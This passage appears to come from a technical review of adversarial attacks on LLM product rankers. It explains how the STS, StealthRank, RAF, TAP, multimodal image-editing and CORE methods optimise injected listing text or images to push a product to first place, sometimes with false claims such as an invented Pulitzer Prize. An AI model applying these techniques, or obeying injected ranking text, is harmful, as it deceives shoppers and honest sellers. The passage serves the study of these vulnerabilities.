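where *a* is an answer that the model gives to the original prompt. The divergence is zero if the model responds to both prompts with exactly the same probabilities. For comparison, GPT-4 read the 100 answers and guessed the instruction. Its guess for the star request was a fluent question with a divergence of 16.3, while the garbled prompt had a divergence of 4.4. When GCG started from GPT-4's guesses, its result beat the guess in 92 per cent of cases. When it started from arbitrary tokens, it did so in 54 per cent.

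The garbled prompts also worked on models that were not used in the search. With GPT-4 as the judge, 75 of the 100 prompts drew a fully faithful answer from Gemini Pro and 62 from GPT-4, but only 36 from Claude 3 Haiku. Many of these prompts still contain the main words of the instruction, so Melamed and colleagues tested whether the models were reading those words and ignoring the rest. They replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown token. On several models, this disturbed the garbled prompts more than the ordinary ones, which means that many of the odd-looking tokens were contributing.

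Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined what individual tokens contribute to garbled prompts. For 208 Wikipedia passages, they found ten-token garbled prompts that made the model Pythia-6.9B write exactly the same continuation as the original passage did. They then deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same, which removed about a fifth of all tokens. The deleted tokens were often digits, punctuation or bits of code, and were probably there only because the search had to fill ten slots.

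Rakotonirina and colleagues next tried 10,000 common tokens as substitutes in each remaining position. In some positions, hundreds of unrelated tokens left the continuation unchanged, so the position had to be filled but not by any particular token. In others, only a few substitutes worked, usually ones with a related meaning, such as "Irish" for "Ireland". The last token was almost impossible to replace, and it usually formed a natural word pair with the start of the continuation. Ordinary prompts behaved similarly in the same tests, and on average 61 per cent of their tokens could be removed without changing the continuation. The researchers conclude that garbled prompts work through the model's normal text processing, which depends less on grammar than human reading does.

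Cherepanova and Zou optimised 20-token prompts to make Llama-2 and Vicuna generate each of 800 target sentences. On average, only about two of the 20 tokens came from the target sentence, and prompts with more of them were not significantly more successful. Some other tokens reflected the source of the text, such as "wiki", which often appeared in prompts for Wikipedia sentences but never in the sentences themselves. On Llama-2, the successful prompts made their targets more probable than a plain instruction to repeat the sentence did, but on Vicuna the plain instruction generally worked better.

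Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70 per cent of these prompts, and removing all the punctuation broke 97 per cent, so the punctuation contributed to their effect. The first figure fits well with Rakotonirina and colleagues' finding that about a fifth of tokens are dispensable, although the models and targets differed.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, make the strongest claim that such text has meaning for models. They searched for garbled versions of short passages that Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could translate back into the original. They then gave the garbled passages to five other models, along with questions in plain English. When the passages described invented people and things, which the models could not know from training, the models answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with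 98 per cent for the original passages. For simple arithmetic problems, the figures were 54 and 88 per cent.

The search began with the words of the original passage, shuffled and mixed with some exclamation marks, which gave it a large advantage. But models given that starting text scored only 54 per cent on the invented facts and 27 per cent on the arithmetic, so the search added something they could use. Duan and colleagues measured how much each token mattered by deleting it and recording the change in the model's internal state. Words from the original passage generally mattered most, and the words of the question helped the model put them in order. Results were much worse when the search could not use the original words. The study shows that models can recover a message from very noisy text, but the search was explicitly designed to preserve one.

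### From garbled prompts to product listings

STS has no message to preserve, and it makes up only part of the prompt. In the experiments of Melamed and colleagues, Rakotonirina and colleagues, and Cherepanova and Zou, the garbled text is the whole request. In a ranking prompt, STS is 30 tokens inside one product's listing, surrounded by the operator's instructions, nine competing products and a clear question from the shopper. STS may have no equivalent of the decisive last token that Rakotonirina and colleagues found, because the shopper's question, and often more product listings, come between the suffix and the answer.

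The role of keywords seems more likely to carry over. The published string for the ColdBrew Master contains the word "Cold", and repeating part of a name might make a ranker more likely to write it. A short target should also help. Cherepanova and Zou's prompts succeeded for 91 per cent of targets of up to ten tokens on Vicuna-7B and 71 per cent on Llama-2-7B. For targets longer than 22 tokens, the rates were below 20 and 10 per cent respectively. The target "1. ColdBrew Master" is well within the ten-token limit.

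The evidence on how individual tokens affect rankers is only anecdotal. Tang and colleagues show a partly ungrammatical StealthRank text that put a coffee machine first. After the search changed one word fragment to "price", the ranker left the machine out of its answer. They show only one outcome for each version, so chance could account for part of the difference. Deleting the tokens of an STS suffix one at a time, and ranking the products repeatedly after each deletion, would show which tokens matter, but Kumar and Lakkaraju report no such test.

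Unreadable text also does not promote products reliably. When Xing and colleagues ran STS on shuffled lists of ten products, the target's average rank was between 5.6 and 6.9 for every ranker and category, compared with the 5.5 they take as the average without an attack. The true baseline may be somewhat worse than 5.5, because a product that the ranker omits counts as lower than tenth, but there is little sign of any benefit. The evidence that nonsense can influence a ranker therefore comes mainly from the two coffee machines in Kumar and Lakkaraju's experiment.

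Those two cases are still informative because better product information cannot explain them. Word fragments and punctuation give a buyer no reason to prefer either machine. Duan and colleagues' results do not rule out that such a string conveys something like "cheap" to the model, but a shopper could not read that claim or check it.

Readers also found STS texts less fluent, less persuasive and more obviously manipulative than StealthRank texts in 183 comparisons that Tang and colleagues collected. These comparisons don't show whether adding an STS suffix makes a listing less appealing. Xing and colleagues left STS out of their reader study because its language was plainly unnatural.

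## Gradient methods that aim for readable text

Two later white-box attacks, StealthRank and Rank Anything First (RAF), try to lower both the ranking loss and a second quantity that rises as the text becomes less natural. StealthRank treats the whole added text as a set of adjustable numbers and turns them into words at the end. RAF works with real words throughout and writes the text from left to right, one token at a time. StealthRank, by Tang and colleagues, is on the programme of ICML 2026, and Xing and colleagues published RAF at ACL in July 2026.

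### Scores in place of words

StealthRank stores the added text as a table of scores, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. A 30-token text for a model with 128,000 tokens needs 3.84 million scores. A function called softmax turns the scores in row *i* into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i(v)=\frac{\exp \tilde y_i(v)}{\sum_{u}\exp \tilde y_i(u)}$$

Here *ỹ*<sub>i</sub>(*v*) is the score of token *v* in that row. The ranker's input at that position is then a blend of tokens. If a row gives "compact" a probability of 0.5, "quiet" 0.3 and "elegant" 0.2, the software averages the numbers the model uses to represent those three tokens, weighted by probability. No real word has the resulting numbers, but the model can still compute with them. A small change in any score now makes only a small change in the ranker's answer, so the search can follow the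 gradient directly and adjust every score at once. GCG computes similar gradients but can only use them to shortlist token swaps.

The search starts from text written by a language model. In *Multimodal Generative Engine Optimization*, which reuses StealthRank's text step, Du, Yu and colleagues (2026) give a model the product description and ask for text that would put the product first. They keep the scores behind each token of the reply rather than the tokens themselves.

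### Three energies and some noise

The search tries to lower an energy, a single number that is low for the kind of text the attacker wants. StealthRank's energy is a weighted sum of three terms:

$$E(\tilde{\mathbf y})=\lambda_{r}E_{\text{rank}}+\lambda_{f}E_{\text{flu}}+\lambda_{w}E_{\text{word}}$$

The rank energy is the cross-entropy loss for an answer that starts with "1." and the product's name. The fluency energy is low when each row's probabilities agree with a language model's predictions for the next word. The word energy measures matches with words that would reveal the attack, such as "rank", "top" and "recommend". Because the words aren't fixed yet, a row that gives "top" a probability of 0.3 counts as a weaker match than one that gives it 0.9.

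Tang and colleagues list seven single words and 22 phrases. Nineteen of the phrases contain one of the seven words, so only "always promote", "must promote" and "always list" add anything new. "Best" isn't on the list. They also use the list to measure how stealthy the finished text is, which favours a method optimised against it.

The paper's formula for the word-energy term seems to have the wrong sign. The paper describes the term as a penalty on listed words, but the energy in the formula falls when the text matches more of the list, so minimising it would encourage those words. The error is probably only in the formula, because listed words became rare when Tang and colleagues gave the term a high weight.

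The final weights were 50 for rank, 5 for listed words and 1 for fluency. The energies are on different scales, so rank doesn't necessarily count fifty times as much as fluency.

At each step, the search moves every score a little way downhill and adds random noise:

$$\tilde{\mathbf y}^{(k+1)}=\tilde{\mathbf y}^{(k)}-\eta\,\nabla E\big(\tilde{\mathbf y}^{(k)}\big)+\boldsymbol\epsilon^{(k)}$$

With the published step size *η* of 0.03, a score whose slope is 4 falls by 0.12, plus or minus the noise **ε**. This procedure is called Langevin dynamics, after a physics model of a particle that drifts downhill while random collisions knock it about. The noise helps the search leave shallow dips where descent without noise would stop. Tang and colleagues run five tables in parallel and keep the text that achieves the best ranking.

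In the last step, decoding, the software picks the highest-scoring token in each row and adds the thirty chosen tokens to the product description.

### StealthRank's own results

Tang and colleagues tested StealthRank on books, cameras and coffee machines from the STS catalogues. With Llama-3.1-8B as the ranker, the target's mean rank was 1.46 for StealthRank, 3.50 for STS and 4.00 for Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), a black-box search in which one model proposes texts and the ranker's output determines which to develop. On selected products from six further categories, including dishwashers and tents, the mean ranks were 1.3 for StealthRank, 2.3 for TAP and 5.2 for STS.

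StealthRank's advantage over TAP depends on the model. On Mistral-7B, StealthRank averaged 1.5 on the STS catalogues and TAP averaged 4.3. On DeepSeek-7B the two tied at 2.1, and on Vicuna-7B TAP was slightly ahead, with 2.4 against StealthRank's 2.5. TAP's text had the lower perplexity for every combination of model and product, ranging from 11 to 40, compared with 34 to 125 for StealthRank's. StealthRank's clearest advantage was in avoiding listed words, which appeared in about 22 per cent of its final texts and 65 per cent of TAP's. The figure for STS was 15 per cent, probably because gibberish rarely contains any particular English word.

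STS and TAP may both have performed worse in this comparison than they could have. STS tested 20 candidate texts per iteration, whereas Zou and colleagues used 512 when they introduced GCG. TAP relies on long prompts that the small models often failed to follow, so Tang and colleagues repeated its runs until the output had a valid format. They also report only the ranks after each attack, so readers can't tell how far the products moved to reach a mean rank of 1.46.

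In their ablation, Tang and colleagues removed or reweighted parts of the energy, using coffee machines as the products and Llama-3.1-8B as the model. Among texts from after the thousandth iteration that put the target first, 62 per cent contained a listed word with the rank energy alone, compared with 6 per cent with all three energies. The mean rank with all three was 1.2.

Perplexity was 60 with the rank energy alone and 72 with all three, so the two added energies did not improve it. These two, which reward fluency and penalise listed words, conflict because avoiding the most natural words for a recommendation leads to odder ones. A high weight on the listed-word term raised perplexity considerably. Removing that term and giving fluency a high weight lowered perplexity but brought the listed words back. In this test, the added energies mainly changed the vocabulary.

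Text with a perplexity of 72 can still be poor English. That score is close to the figure of about 60 that Cherepanova and Zou measured for ordinary prompts on a related model, but the StealthRank texts that Tang and colleagues print have doubled articles, missing nouns and broken words. The predictable text between these errors lowers the average perplexity.

### What decoding loses

The search improves a table of word blends, but the shop's ranker receives actual words. Suppose that in one position a half-and-half blend of "quiet" and "cheap" gives a loss of 0.6, while "quiet" alone gives 1.3 and "cheap" alone gives 1.5. The gradient leads the search to the blend, but decoding has to choose one of the two words, and even the better choice more than doubles the loss.

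This can happen in all thirty rows at once. The search also tuned each row while the others were still blends, so a word that suited the blends may not suit the words that replace them. GCG avoids the problem by computing the true loss of every candidate text before accepting a swap.

Decoding can also make the result jump. If "quiet" has a score of 2.01 and "cheap" has 2.00, a tiny adjustment can change which word is chosen. Tang and colleagues saw such jumps between consecutive evaluations. In one run, a camera ranked first and then disappeared from the answer. They attribute this to a single changed token, although the two texts they print differ in two words.

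Xing and colleagues found that StealthRank's loss kept falling until the search converged, but that the decoded text was often best at an early step. They print three runs on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Target | Rank with the starting text | Rank partway through | Rank at iteration 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 7 | 1 (iteration 299) | 9 |
| Camera | 11 | 1 (iteration 199) | 1 |
| Coffee machine | 1 | 7 (iteration 199) | 11 |

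A rank of 11 presumably means that the answer left the product out. The book gained six places and then lost eight, even though the loss was still falling. The coffee machine ranked best before any optimisation, when its text mostly repeated the prompt used to generate it. An attacker therefore has to decode the text and rank the list regularly instead of waiting for the lowest loss. Xing and colleagues chose these single runs as illustrations, so they don't show how often the rank gets worse during optimisation.

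### Writing one token at a time

RAF never leaves the space of real tokens. Xing and colleagues adapted its two-stage search from a 2023 jailbreak method by Zhu and colleagues. For each new position, the algorithm does the following:

1. It puts a random token after the product description and the part of the text already written.
2. It gives every token in the vocabulary a rough score, which combines the gradient of the ranking loss with the token's probability as the next word, and shortlists the best 512.
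3. It tries each shortlisted token in place and computes the exact ranking loss and the exact readability loss.
4. It adds the two losses, using a weight that depends on how predictable the next word is.
5. It draws one token at random, with better chances for tokens with a lower combined loss.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until the top candidate comes up again or the combined loss settles. It then fixes the token and moves on to the next position.

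The readability part of the rough score in step 2 is exact, because one run of a language model gives the exact probability of every possible next token. The ranking part is a first-order estimate with the same weakness as in GCG, which is why step 3 is necessary. The printed algorithm also has a sign problem in step 2, because the gradient's sign in the first line would favour tokens that raise the ranking loss, while the second line favours likely tokens. Reversing the sign in the first line makes the shortlist favour likely tokens that should also lower the ranking loss.

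The readability loss of a candidate *x*′ is the negative logarithm of its probability after the description and the text so far. The combined loss is

$$\mathcal L(x')=w_{\text{tar}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{tar}}(x')+w_{\text{read}}\,\mathcal L_{\text{read}}(x')$$

where the first term concerns the target product's name in the ranker's answer. Xing and colleagues fixed *w*<sub>tar</sub> at 40. They found that a fixed readability weight led the search to favour one aim over the other at every position, so they made it depend on entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over possible next tokens:

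$$w_{\text{read}}=\beta\cdot\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}}$$

*H* is the entropy of the model's prediction, and *H*<sub>max</sub> is the entropy when all tokens are equally likely, which equals the logarithm of the vocabulary size. For a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, *H*<sub>max</sub> is 11.76 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Xing and colleagues set *β* to 2.

A confident prediction might have an entropy of 2 nats, equivalent to a choice among about seven equally likely words. The readability weight is then 2 × (11.76 − 2)/11.76, or about 1.66. At 8 nats, equivalent to about 3,000 equally likely words, the weight falls to about 0.64.

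In an invented example, candidate token A has a ranking loss of 1.40 and a probability of 0.2 as the next word, while candidate token B has a ranking loss of 1.30 and a probability of 0.005.

| Prediction | Readability weight | Combined loss of A | Combined loss of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (2 nats) | 1.66 | 58.7 | 60.8 |
| Uncertain (8 nats) | 0.64 | 57.0 | 55.4 |

A has the lower loss when the prediction is confident, and B when it is uncertain. A drop of 0.1 in the ranking loss can offset choosing a token 11 times less likely when the prediction is confident, and about 500 times less likely when it is uncertain. RAF therefore tends to choose unusual words where many words could plausibly follow, and a reader is less likely to notice them there.

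The random draw in step 5 gives each token a chance proportional to exp(−*L*/*τ*), where *L* is its combined loss and *τ* is a temperature. In the confident case with *τ* at 1, the search would pick A about nine times out of ten. A higher temperature makes the odds more even. The randomness lets the search pass over a token that has the lowest loss now but leads to a poor result later.

RAF doesn't revise earlier tokens, so each token has to improve the ranking given only the text before it. This encourages texts that work while they are still short. Xing and colleagues found that ten tokens from RAF promoted products more than thirty tokens from StealthRank or STS did.

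### RAF against StealthRank and STS

Xing and colleagues compared the three attacks on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used the same three product categories as Tang and colleagues, gave each attack 30 tokens, and tested every product ten times, shuffling the list each time. The table averages the three categories and adds Tang and colleagues' own results for StealthRank.

| Ranker | StealthRank in Tang and colleagues | StealthRank in Xing and colleagues | STS in Xing and colleagues | RAF in Xing and colleagues |
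|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.5 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 2.1 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 3.9 |

RAF had the best mean rank for every combination of model and category. Its mean rank was always better than 5.5, the average place in a list of ten, though only slightly for books on DeepSeek-7B (5.33). StealthRank's was better than 5.5 in five of the twelve combinations. The description and added text together had a perplexity of 11 to 29 for RAF and 40 to 96 for StealthRank. Although RAF does not penalise listed words, they appeared in 19 per cent of its texts, compared with 24 per cent of StealthRank's.

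The two sets of StealthRank results are hard to reconcile. Xing and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for always placing the promoted product last, which could explain part of the gap if StealthRank's texts were overfitted to that position. But Nimase and colleagues report that the released code of all three attacks shuffles the products during the search, which should have reduced such overfitting. Tang and colleagues also suggest that StealthRank is robust to changes in position. They kept the text with the best ranking, which may also explain part of the gap, since the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

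Prompt formatting is another uncertainty. Nimase and colleagues found that the released StealthRank and RAF code formats Llama-3.1 prompts with Llama-2's markers. If the published experiments used that code, the ranker in the Llama-3.1 rows received badly formatted prompts. That can't explain the disagreement on the other three models.

Unfamiliarity with the older method is an unlikely explanation, because Xiyang Hu co-wrote both papers. He also co-wrote the benchmark paper by Nimase and colleagues and the image-attack paper by Du and colleagues, so the tests in these four papers are not fully independent.

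### Why a readability constraint can strengthen an attack

Xing and colleagues also ran RAF on Llama-3.1-8B with each of its two aims removed in turn:

| Objective | Mean rank | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking and readability | 3.69 | 14.1 |
| Ranking only | 5.01 | 75.1 |
| Readability only | 5.81 | 13.1 |

The readability-only version serves as a control because it adds natural text of the same length that isn't optimised to promote the product. Its mean rank of 5.81 suggests that a longer description doesn't help by itself. Compared with this control, the full method gains about two places and the ranking-only version gains less than one.

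A readability constraint can't reduce the lowest possible loss, because a search without the constraint can also choose any readable text. The improvement must therefore mean that either RAF searches badly without the constraint, or a low ranking loss poorly predicts the rank in the finished answer.

Some evidence suggests that the search works poorly without the readability term. The shortlist changed greatly from one step to the next, which Xing and colleagues think is why the search struggled to settle on a token. The search also took several times as long as it did with the term. The gradient gives only a rough estimate for each of the 128,000 tokens, and the tokens with the most promising estimates may often be those with the largest errors. Adding an exact readability score could keep many of these tokens off the shortlist.

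The ranking loss may also be too narrow a target. It measures how likely the ranker is to write the product's name at a particular point in its answer, but the test uses the whole answer and lists in new orders. Strange tokens may work only in the contexts used during the search, whereas ordinary praise means much the same anywhere in the list, so its effect may carry over better. Xing and colleagues similarly credit natural wording for RAF's ability to work on other small open models.

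Comparing the ranking losses of the two versions would help to separate these explanations. If the ranking-only version reached a lower loss but a worse rank, the problem would lie in the loss function, whereas a higher loss would mean the problem lay in the search. Xing and colleagues report only rank and perplexity for this ablation. They also tuned RAF's settings with both aims in place, which may have put the reduced versions at a disadvantage.

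Too much emphasis on readability can produce fluent text that does not improve an item's ranking. Xing and colleagues give the example of a camera listing whose added text described at length the camera's suitability for film and television but did not raise its rank.

They blame the entropy-based weight. When the model is confident about the next word, readability can outweigh ranking, even though the readability weight never exceeds 2 and the ranking weight is 40. Suppose the model gives one next word a probability of 0.99 and an alternative 0.0001. The alternative's readability loss is 9.2 higher, which at a weight of 1.98 adds 18.2 to its combined loss. To make up for that, the alternative would have to lower the ranking loss by 0.46, which is a lot for one token. The model's confidence both increases the unlikely word's loss and raises the weight on that loss. The search then picks the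 predictable word, which may make the word after it predictable as well.

### Fluent and false

Neither StealthRank nor RAF checks whether its text is true. One RAF text led Llama-3.1-8B to rank a book called *The Lost Expedition* first. The text begins by falsely claiming that the book won the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction.

A token-by-token search can easily arrive at such a claim. Once a text says that a novel won something, the name of a famous prize is a likely continuation, so the readability loss is low. A prize is also a reason to recommend the book, so the ranking loss probably falls too. Honest text can use this advantage only if the product has won something. Another RAF text put a coffee machine first with the claim that many users praise its ease of use and the quality of its coffee. The search would have produced that sentence whether or not anybody had praised the machine.

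A ranker that moves up a novel because its listing falsely claims a prize is responding sensibly to the listing, as it would be with a false price. It fails only to check the claim, and the same lie could persuade a human shopper. RAF's mean rank of 3.69 may reflect both this failure and real errors in judging the text. The ablation can't separate the two, because removing the readability term also removes most of the search's ability to produce a coherent claim.

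A better control would be a false but persuasive sentence that a person or a language model wrote without any search. If that sentence promoted the item as well as RAF's text does, the optimisation would add little to the effect of the false claim. Du and colleagues ran a related comparison on a ranker that uses pictures as well as text.

### Rankers that also read images

Du and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. They collected product pages from Amazon in ten categories. The model received a picture, a name and a description for each of ten products, then ranked the products. Each product was the target in turn.

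Their method alternates between text and image. In the text step, it holds the picture fixed and improves a suffix with StealthRank's three energies. In the image step, it holds the suffix fixed and changes the picture by projected gradient descent:

$$I^{(k+1)}=I^{(k)}-\alpha\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{I}\mathcal L_{\text{image}}\big)$$

The method moves each colour value in the picture up or down by the same small amount *α*, in whichever direction should reduce the loss, then keeps the values within the valid range. The image loss combines the usual ranking loss with two penalties. A smoothness penalty discourages sharp differences between the changes to neighbouring pixels, and a magnitude penalty discourages large changes, particularly to the product rather than the background.

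Pictures suit gradient search better than words do. A colour value can move slightly in either direction and the result is still a picture, so an image attack has no equivalent of StealthRank's costly decoding step. This may be part of the reason why changing only the image worked better than changing only the text:

| Change to the listing | Average change in rank |
|---|---|
| Copy and picture edited by commercial models | −0.30 |
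| Optimised text only | −0.73 |
| Optimised image only | −1.30 |
| Both together | −2.25 |

Negative numbers are improvements. The largest possible average improvement in a list of ten products is −4.5, because moving each product in turn to first place would gain it between zero and nine places. Du and colleagues compare their results with this figure, but wrongly describe it as the expected change under random promotion. The combined attack achieved half of the possible gain, and the text alone achieved about a sixth.

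Du and colleagues conclude that text and image reinforce each other, because the combined gain of 2.25 places exceeds the sum of the separate gains, 2.03. They give no margin of error, so a difference this small could easily be chance. The gap is larger between either optimised version and the edits made by commercial models, in which GPT-4o-mini added text and an image model reworked the picture, both without access to the ranker. This suggests that optimisation adds something beyond ordinary sales copy, at least on this ranker. However, GPT-4o-mini was not told to invent awards, so the comparison doesn't show how well convincing false claims would work.

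The text is still hard to read. In the printed example, a suffix with missing words and broken grammar moves a basketball from third to first, while GPT-4o-mini's polished paragraph leaves it in third.

The penalties on the image had a similar effect to RAF's readability term, up to a point. With both at a weight of 10, the average gain was 1.53 places, and with both at 5 it was 2.25. Removing only the magnitude penalty raised the gain to 2.72, the best result, but visibly distorted the picture. Removing the smoothness penalty as well reduced the gain to 2.29. Du and colleagues suspect that the unrestricted search overfitted to an answer that begins with "1." and the product's name. When the model opened with an introductory sentence instead, the attack failed. If they are right, the smoothness penalty helped because the loss targeted an opening that the model did not always use.

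Some listings needed only slight changes, but one product that rose from tenth to first had obvious artefacts in its listing. Du and colleagues call the image changes imperceptible based on their penalties and example pictures, but they did not test this on human viewers. Their threat model assumes that a seller tunes the listing on an open model without knowing which model will rank it, but the experiments used Qwen2.5-VL-7B for both tuning and ranking.

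## Search that only queries the ranker

A black-box attacker can still add text to the target item, run the ranking and check the item's new position. GCG works poorly with such coarse feedback, because swapping a single token rarely moves an item by a whole place. Black-box searches usually have a language model rewrite whole sentences instead. The model draws on what it has learned about persuasive text, rather than on a gradient, to propose changes to test.

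Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) searches for adversarial text using only queries to the model. Mehrotra and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to make models answer harmful requests, and *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to rankings. A conversational search engine retrieves web pages and has an LLM write an answer about them. In the paper's experiments, a shopper asks for recommendations, the prompt contains eight product pages, and the LLM writes a paragraph about each product, starting with the best.

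### How TAP works on a ranking

Pfrommer and colleagues give the first product in the answer a score of 8, the second 7, and so on down to 1, with 0 for a product that the answer omits. The search looks for the added text *a* with the highest average score:

$$\max_{a\in A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,u}\big[s(a;\pi,u)\big]$$

Here *A* is the set of texts the attacker may use, *π* is a random order of the pages, *u* is the ranker's random choice of words, and *s* is the target's score.

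A second language model, the attacker model, writes the texts. It receives the product description, the earlier texts on the same branch of the tree, the ranker's answers to them and their average scores. Each round has three steps:

1. For every text still in the search, the attacker model considers why it did well or badly and writes several new versions.
2. The ranker ranks the products with each new version in place, using a shuffled list each time, and the software averages the target's scores.
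3. If a version scores above a set threshold, the search returns it. Otherwise, the software keeps the best versions for the next round and drops the rest.

Mehrotra and colleagues needed another language model to judge whether an answer was harmful and to remove texts that had gone off topic. A ranking search doesn't need a model to judge the answer, because software can read the target's rank from it.

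The tree below is an invented example of a search to promote a kettle in a list of eight items. The search starts with three texts, keeps the best two after each round, and writes two new versions of each. It stops when the average rank is better than 2, meaning a score above 7.

| Round | Text | Developed from | Ranks in two shuffled lists | Average rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | – | 6, 8 | 7.0 | dropped |
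| 1 | B | – | 4, 5 | 4.5 | kept |
| 1 | C | – | 7, 5 | 6.0 | kept |
| 2 | B1 | B | 2, 3 | 2.5 | kept |
| 2 | B2 | B | 6, 7 | 6.5 | dropped |
| 2 | C1 | C | 3, 4 | 3.5 | kept |
| 2 | C2 | C | 5, 6 | 5.5 | dropped |
| 3 | B3 | B1 | 2, 3 | 2.5 | not needed |
| 3 | B4 | B1 | 4, 2 | 3.0 | not needed |
| 3 | C3 | C1 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | returned |
| 3 | C4 | C1 | 3, 3 | 3.0 | not needed |

The winning text comes from C, which was well behind B after the first round. A search that kept only the best text after each round would have discarded C.

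This tree took 22 rankings. Pfrommer and colleagues started with three roots, wrote three versions of every surviving text, kept at most five texts per round, and stopped after five rounds. Those settings allow about 70 texts and 140 rankings per product, compared with 256,000 candidates in a full GCG run.

With only two rankings per text, luck strongly affects which texts pass. Suppose a text puts the product first in 30 per cent of lists and second in another 20 per cent. It passes the threshold if both rankings put the product first, or if one puts it first and the other second. Its chance of passing is 0.3² + 2 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 21 per cent. So a text that misses the top two half the time still passes about one test in five, and the search runs many tests. Pfrommer and colleagues say that cost limited them to two rankings and a shallow tree, and that a company promoting only a few pages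 could afford much more.

### Product names, page content and position

Pfrommer and colleagues collected 1,147 product pages from manufacturers' websites into a dataset called RAGDOLL. Their experiments used a subset of 50 categories, from shampoo to lawn mowers, with eight products of different brands in each.

Before attacking any pages, they measured what determines a product's rank. A ranker may favour a brand because of what it learned in training, whatever the page says. To separate the effect of the brand from that of the page's text, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each page for the other products in its category, changing only the brand and model names. The rankers then ordered 80 lists per category, each combining names, pages and positions at random.

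The measure of influence is the F-statistic, which compares the variation between groups of scores with the variation inside them:

$$F=\frac{\sum_{g} n_g(\bar s_g-\bar s)^2/(k-1)}{\sum_{g}\sum_{i}(s_{gi}-\bar s_g)^2/(N-k)}$$

There are *N* scores in *k* groups, group *g* has *n*<sub>g</sub> scores with mean *s̄*<sub>g</sub>, and *s̄* is the overall mean. A value near 1 means that the grouping makes no real difference. Suppose three names and two pages produce these scores:

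| | Page X | Page Y |
|---|---|---|
| Name A | 7 | 8 |
| Name B | 5 | 4 |
| Name C | 1 | 2 |

In this example, the name accounts for nearly all of the differences. The means are 7.5, 4.5 and 1.5 when grouped by name, and *F* is 36. The means are 4.3 and 4.7 when grouped by page, and *F* is about 0.02.

The real rankers differed a great deal. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B depended heavily on product names. Page content had very little effect on GPT-4 Turbo, with some exceptions. For example, it generally ranked the Samsung tablet highly, but not when the name was paired with the page of the lowest-ranked tablet, made by CHUWI. All the models favoured products near the start of the prompt, although the instructions asked for the best products first. This effect was largest for Mixtral 8x22, with a median *F* for position of about 127. With an effect that large, an average of two rankings may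 depend more on where the target was in the prompt than on the text under test.

### How far the products moved

In each category, Pfrommer and colleagues promoted the product with the lowest average score. The results are from 2024, and developers have since replaced all of the models tested.

| Ranker | Average gain in score | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6.02 | 96% |
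| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.00 | 83% |
| Mixtral 8x22 | 4.13 | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.38 | 58% |
| Sonar Large Online (texts from GPT-4 Turbo) | 2.89 | 54% |

The last column shows the gain as a percentage of the largest gain possible from the product's starting score. A product that starts with an average score of 2 can gain at most 6 points, so a gain of 5 is 83 per cent.

The gain on GPT-4 Turbo is surprising because ordinary page content had so little influence on its rankings. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions makes them sensitive to apparent instructions anywhere in the input. Their published examples fit this explanation, mixing praise for the product with direct requests to list it first, much like handwritten prompt injections. GPT-4 Turbo was also easier to manipulate than the less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo.

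Choosing the lowest-scoring product exaggerates the gains slightly. The lowest of eight noisy averages is probably a little too low, so the product would tend to do better in new rankings even without an attack. This effect can't explain a rise of five or six places. A more serious problem is that the experiment, like the STS one, has no control text, such as the attacker model's first draft.

There is some evidence that the altered pages would still reach the ranker. Retrieval systems often represent a page as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its subject, and look for pages whose embeddings resemble the query's. Pfrommer and colleagues used one embedding model and found a median similarity of 0.93 between a page and its altered version, compared with 0.47 between pairs of unrelated pages.

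### The test on a commercial search model

Sonar Large Online, in the last row of the table, was a web-connected model from the search company Perplexity. Pfrommer and colleagues put ordinary and altered copies of the product pages on their own server and asked Sonar to recommend products from those addresses. They gave the files random names so that the names could not influence the ranking, and repeated the added text throughout each altered page in case the software read only part of it.

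The texts tested on Sonar came from the earlier attack on GPT-4 Turbo, so the search used no feedback from Sonar. They still closed more than half the gap to first place, even though they passed through page-reading software that the researchers could not inspect. The researchers wrote the prompt and chose the pages, which an outside seller could not do for an ordinary shopper's search.

In May 2024, the researchers tested Perplexity's public search tool on only one product, a blender, using three pages they supplied themselves. With the altered page, the tool consistently recommended the blender, and two answers repeated a sentence dictated by the added text. They call this evidence anecdotal and say the effect might not last, since the company can change the tool at any time.

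### CORE

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents two ways to attack a ranker whose weights are secret, both called CORE. One uses a model that the attacker can inspect in place of the ranker, and the other queries the real ranker.

The replacement, called a shadow model, is Llama-3.1-8B. Its prompt includes a few of the real ranker's earlier answers as examples to imitate, and its weights stay unchanged. The attacker then uses the shadow model's gradients to adjust a continuous version of a 20-token text for 2,000 steps, adding some random noise, and converts the result to the nearest real tokens. This method resembles StealthRank without the terms for fluency and listed words, and it produces gibberish.

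Jin and colleagues checked the imitation by comparing the shadow model's recommendations for ten products with those of the real rankers. GPT-4o rated their similarity in meaning and style between 3.8 and 4.7 out of 5, and human ratings were slightly lower. But two models can write similar recommendations and still rank the products differently, or react differently to the same odd tokens.

They also derive a bound on what an imperfect imitation costs. If the two models' scores for any text differ by at most *δ*, and the text has a probability *p* of reaching first place on the shadow model, then

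$$P_{\text{real}}(\text{first})\ \ge\ p\,e^{-\delta}$$

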